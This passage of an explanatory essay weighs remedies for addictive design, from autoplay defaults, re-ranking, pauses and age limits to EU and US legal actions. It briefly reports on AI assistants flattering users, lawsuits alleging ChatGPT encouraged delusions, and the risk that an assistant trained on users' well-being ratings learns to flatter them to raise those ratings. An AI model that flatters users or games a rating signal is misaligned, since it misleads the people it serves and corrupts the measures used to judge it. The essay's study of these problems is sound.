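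Small experiments suggest that design changes can shorten sessions. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner and colleagues studied 76 American subscribers and found that turning autoplay off shortened their sessions and reduced their daily viewing. The participants disagreed about whether autoplay did more harm than good. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), Ruiz and colleagues made some of their 30 participants react to each post before they could see the next. These participants remembered the posts better than those with an endless scroll, but most found the design frustrating. Neither study tested whether watching or scrolling less made people better off.

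### Ranking by something other than engagement

Re-ranking tweets by what users said they wanted made the feed less angry, but Milli and colleagues tested this only in a simulation. Companies can also keep optimising for use, but over a longer period. In *Notifications* (2022), Meta's data scientists describe a test in which Facebook sent some people only the few notifications most relevant to them. These people used the app less at first, but their use recovered over the following year and eventually rose. They were also more satisfied. If Facebook had ended the test after a month, it would have concluded that sending fewer notifications was a mistake.

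TikTok has tested design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). TikTok withheld the changes from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users, including a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparisons of this kind are the best way to learn whether a safeguard works, but TikTok ran this one without outside scrutiny and left the control group unprotected.

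A more unusual proposal gives the software a second goal of sending people away. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, built a recommender with two modules. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user declines. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use goes on too long.

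They tested it only on simulated users, who chose partly by habit and partly by planning ahead. A short visit could turn into a long one, which had unpleasant after-effects. For each type of user, they ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps and compared the design with one in which both modules pursued engagement.

With the engagement-only version, most users who found nearly all content addictive became addicted, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Adding the opposing module reduced addiction, but many users eventually stopped visiting, which few companies would accept. The best version let both modules learn from every interaction. More of its users settled into mixing short visits with other activities, and Livella and colleagues report that engagement did not fall. Some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

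The simulation shows that the two goals can coexist when the researchers have already decided which activities are healthy. A real platform does not have that information. The second module counts any avoidance as a success, so it would steer people away from a good documentary as readily as from their fortieth clip.

### Making assistants flatter less

Training against sycophancy resembles adding the white grid to solar panels, because both weaken the cue and leave the useful part in place. It seems to reduce sycophancy in the replies themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in early measurements, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users than with the latest version of GPT-4o. Naveed and Fain greatly reduced sycophancy in a newer model with a few lines of instruction.

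Neither result shows that users' friendships or decisions improved. Overcorrection is also a risk, because an assistant that automatically criticises is no better at judging a quarrel than one that always agrees.

If only one company removes flattery, it may lose users to a more agreeable competitor. A rule that applied to every company would reduce that risk, but it would need a definition of excessive agreement precise enough to enforce.

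### Pauses and defaults

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 people who used an app that adds a short pause before other apps open. They abandoned 36 per cent of their attempts to open an app, and the number of attempts fell by 37 per cent over six weeks. In a separate experiment, offering people a button to turn back had the largest effect, and the delay also helped.

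These people had chosen to install the pause. A prompt that users didn't ask for can have a much smaller effect. According to a complaint by Kentucky, parts of which NPR published in 2024, TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Voluntary time limits probably also work best for people who want them.

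A default affects even people who never open the settings. If autoplay were off by default, those who wanted it could still turn it on, and the effort would fall on them rather than on people who want to stop.

### Keeping children off

Age limits are like netting a pond to keep animals out, and they could spare teenagers from having to leave a platform while their peers stay. Australia's limit took effect on 10 December 2025 and requires the platforms it covers to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The following month, the country's online safety regulator said that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts.

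That figure shows that the platforms acted, but not that the teenagers are happier or even that they stopped watching, since some services work without an account. Australia introduced the limit everywhere on the same day, so researchers will have to compare under-16s with slightly older teenagers or with children abroad. A child who obeys the limit is left out if most of the class gets round it.

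### Teaching people about the trap

The trained quolls learned because they were sick soon after eating, whereas media education usually gives people only a warning. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), Guess and colleagues showed people Facebook's tips for spotting false stories. The tips increased the difference between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5 per cent in the United States and 17.5 per cent among highly educated Indians, but had no effect in a largely rural Indian sample.

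A short lesson can help some people read a cue correctly, but judging a headline is much easier than predicting how a year of using Instagram will affect you. With AI, a label did not stop flattery from persuading people, and a warning about lost skills barely changed how much parents would pay.

### Getting everyone to leave together

Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that the average student, counting non-users, would pay $43 for TikTok to disappear from campus for four weeks. Students who would pay for this need a different kind of help. The researchers discuss voluntary coordination, taxes or fees, broad limits on children's use and stronger antitrust enforcement.

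Some American parents sign a pledge called Wait Until 8th, agreeing not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the child's grade have signed, so no family has to go first. It relies on parents to enforce it, and adult users have no parent to do so.

A fee could help keep adults who agree to leave a platform together from returning. The average student valued four weeks of TikTok at $55 while others were on it and $39 once they had left. If the four weeks cost $45, the average student would stay on a busy platform but would not return to one that everyone had left. A fee above $55 would make the average student leave even without an agreement. But a fee takes money from everyone who stays, including those who benefit from the platform, and it deters the poor more than the rich.

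Bursztyn and colleagues think their findings give the most support to restricting features that penalise people who don't use the product. For example, a rule might require a platform to let people without accounts read a sports club's announcements. Compared with a world without TikTok, staying on it costs the average user $24, and being the only one to leave costs $79. If better access for non-users cut the $79 to $20, leaving alone would be $4 better than staying. Nobody has tested whether such a rule could reduce the penalty by nearly that much. It might not, because most of what people miss may be the shared jokes rather than the information.

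### European law

The EU already has a law that reaches addictive design. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission has used it several times in 2026:

- In February it objected to TikTok's endless scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports.
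- In July it told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram or face a fine, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.
- In November it challenged the ranking behind TikTok's For You feed, which recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when that is content about sadness or body image.

All of these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the November case concerns TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that users would be better off with another feed, and even final findings would not show that the feed is a trap.

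Officials say the November case is the first to challenge engagement-based ranking directly. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, concentrating on those that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Martin reports that the Commission thinks TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The Commission wants TikTok to rank videos by what users explicitly say they want instead of by signals such as how long they watch.

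Two proposals would go beyond the DSA. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force and allow fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

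According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed Act would require services to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company designed them to do so or could reasonably have foreseen it. Examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as a clarification of existing law. In Kleinberg's model the user goes wrong by continuing, and under the proposal European consumer law would treat continuing as a decision that a company can unfairly distort.

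The Commission considered switching these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with users struggling with confusing settings and then blaming the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. People who answer consultations are not typical, but the objection to making users opt out is sound, because an off switch does most for people who know they have a problem and will look for the switch.

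### Verdicts, allegations and companion laws in the United States

A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Jurors found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta and YouTube have both appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Because the case concerned harm to one person, the jury did not have to decide whether the platforms leave most young users worse off.

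Many other claims are still only allegations. Dozens of states have sued Meta since 2023, claiming that it built features to keep children using Instagram and Facebook compulsively. TikTok has settled a case in Alabama, which does not establish that the claims were true. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) summarises their claims, including that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and that OpenAI presented it as safe for children when it was not. OpenAI says that its protections for young people lead the industry.

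New York and California have laws specific to companion chatbots, in force since November 2025 and January 2026 respectively. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires the same reminder for users the operator knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. California legislators dropped an earlier clause against unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use.

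A reminder every three hours that the chatbot is software will rarely appear, since most conversations end sooner. It may help someone who has begun to believe the chatbot is conscious, but probably not the much larger number who know it is software and trust its advice anyway.

### What the remedies could cost

Every restrictive remedy takes something from people the product was serving well. Someone who listens to a long playlist while ironing loses a convenience when autoplay is removed, and a gay teenager in a small town may lose the only people they can confide in when an age limit closes their account. Robertson and Blumstein suggest that managers give low priority to traps with weak effects. For adults on Facebook, where the measured harm is small, this favours changes that are easy to make and reverse, such as new default settings, over bans or heavy fees.

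The objection that a remedy is paternalistic is weakest against an off switch, which only people who want it will use, and strongest against a ban for adults. A default falls in between, because anyone can change it but many people won't. Age limits are easier to defend, since we already restrict children's choices for their own good, although a 15-year-old could reasonably ask for better evidence than now exists.

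Restrictions on ranking also raise questions of free expression. The videos in the EU's November case were legal, and some people who watch videos about sadness are looking for company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech, but it left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting addictive feeds for children, but blocked its rule about hiding like counts. Rules about autoplay or endless scroll are easier to defend on free-expression grounds than rules about ranking, because they don't depend on what a post contains.

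Replacing engagement with a measure of welfare may give companies and creators a new target. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", giving comments and reshares much more weight than likes. Mark Zuckerberg said the change would be good for people's well-being. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's researchers had found the change was making the feed angrier, because outrage draws comments. Like the restorers in Oregon, the company had produced a sign of something good, in this case comments, without the conversation between friends that usually came with it.

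Surveys can have the same problem. A platform could ask for ratings just after a funny video, and an assistant trained on users' ratings of their own well-being might learn to flatter users because this raises their ratings. One precaution is to train a system on one measure and check it with another that its developers never see. The Commission keeps its methods for testing TikTok secret for this reason, but the secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the tests measure harm.
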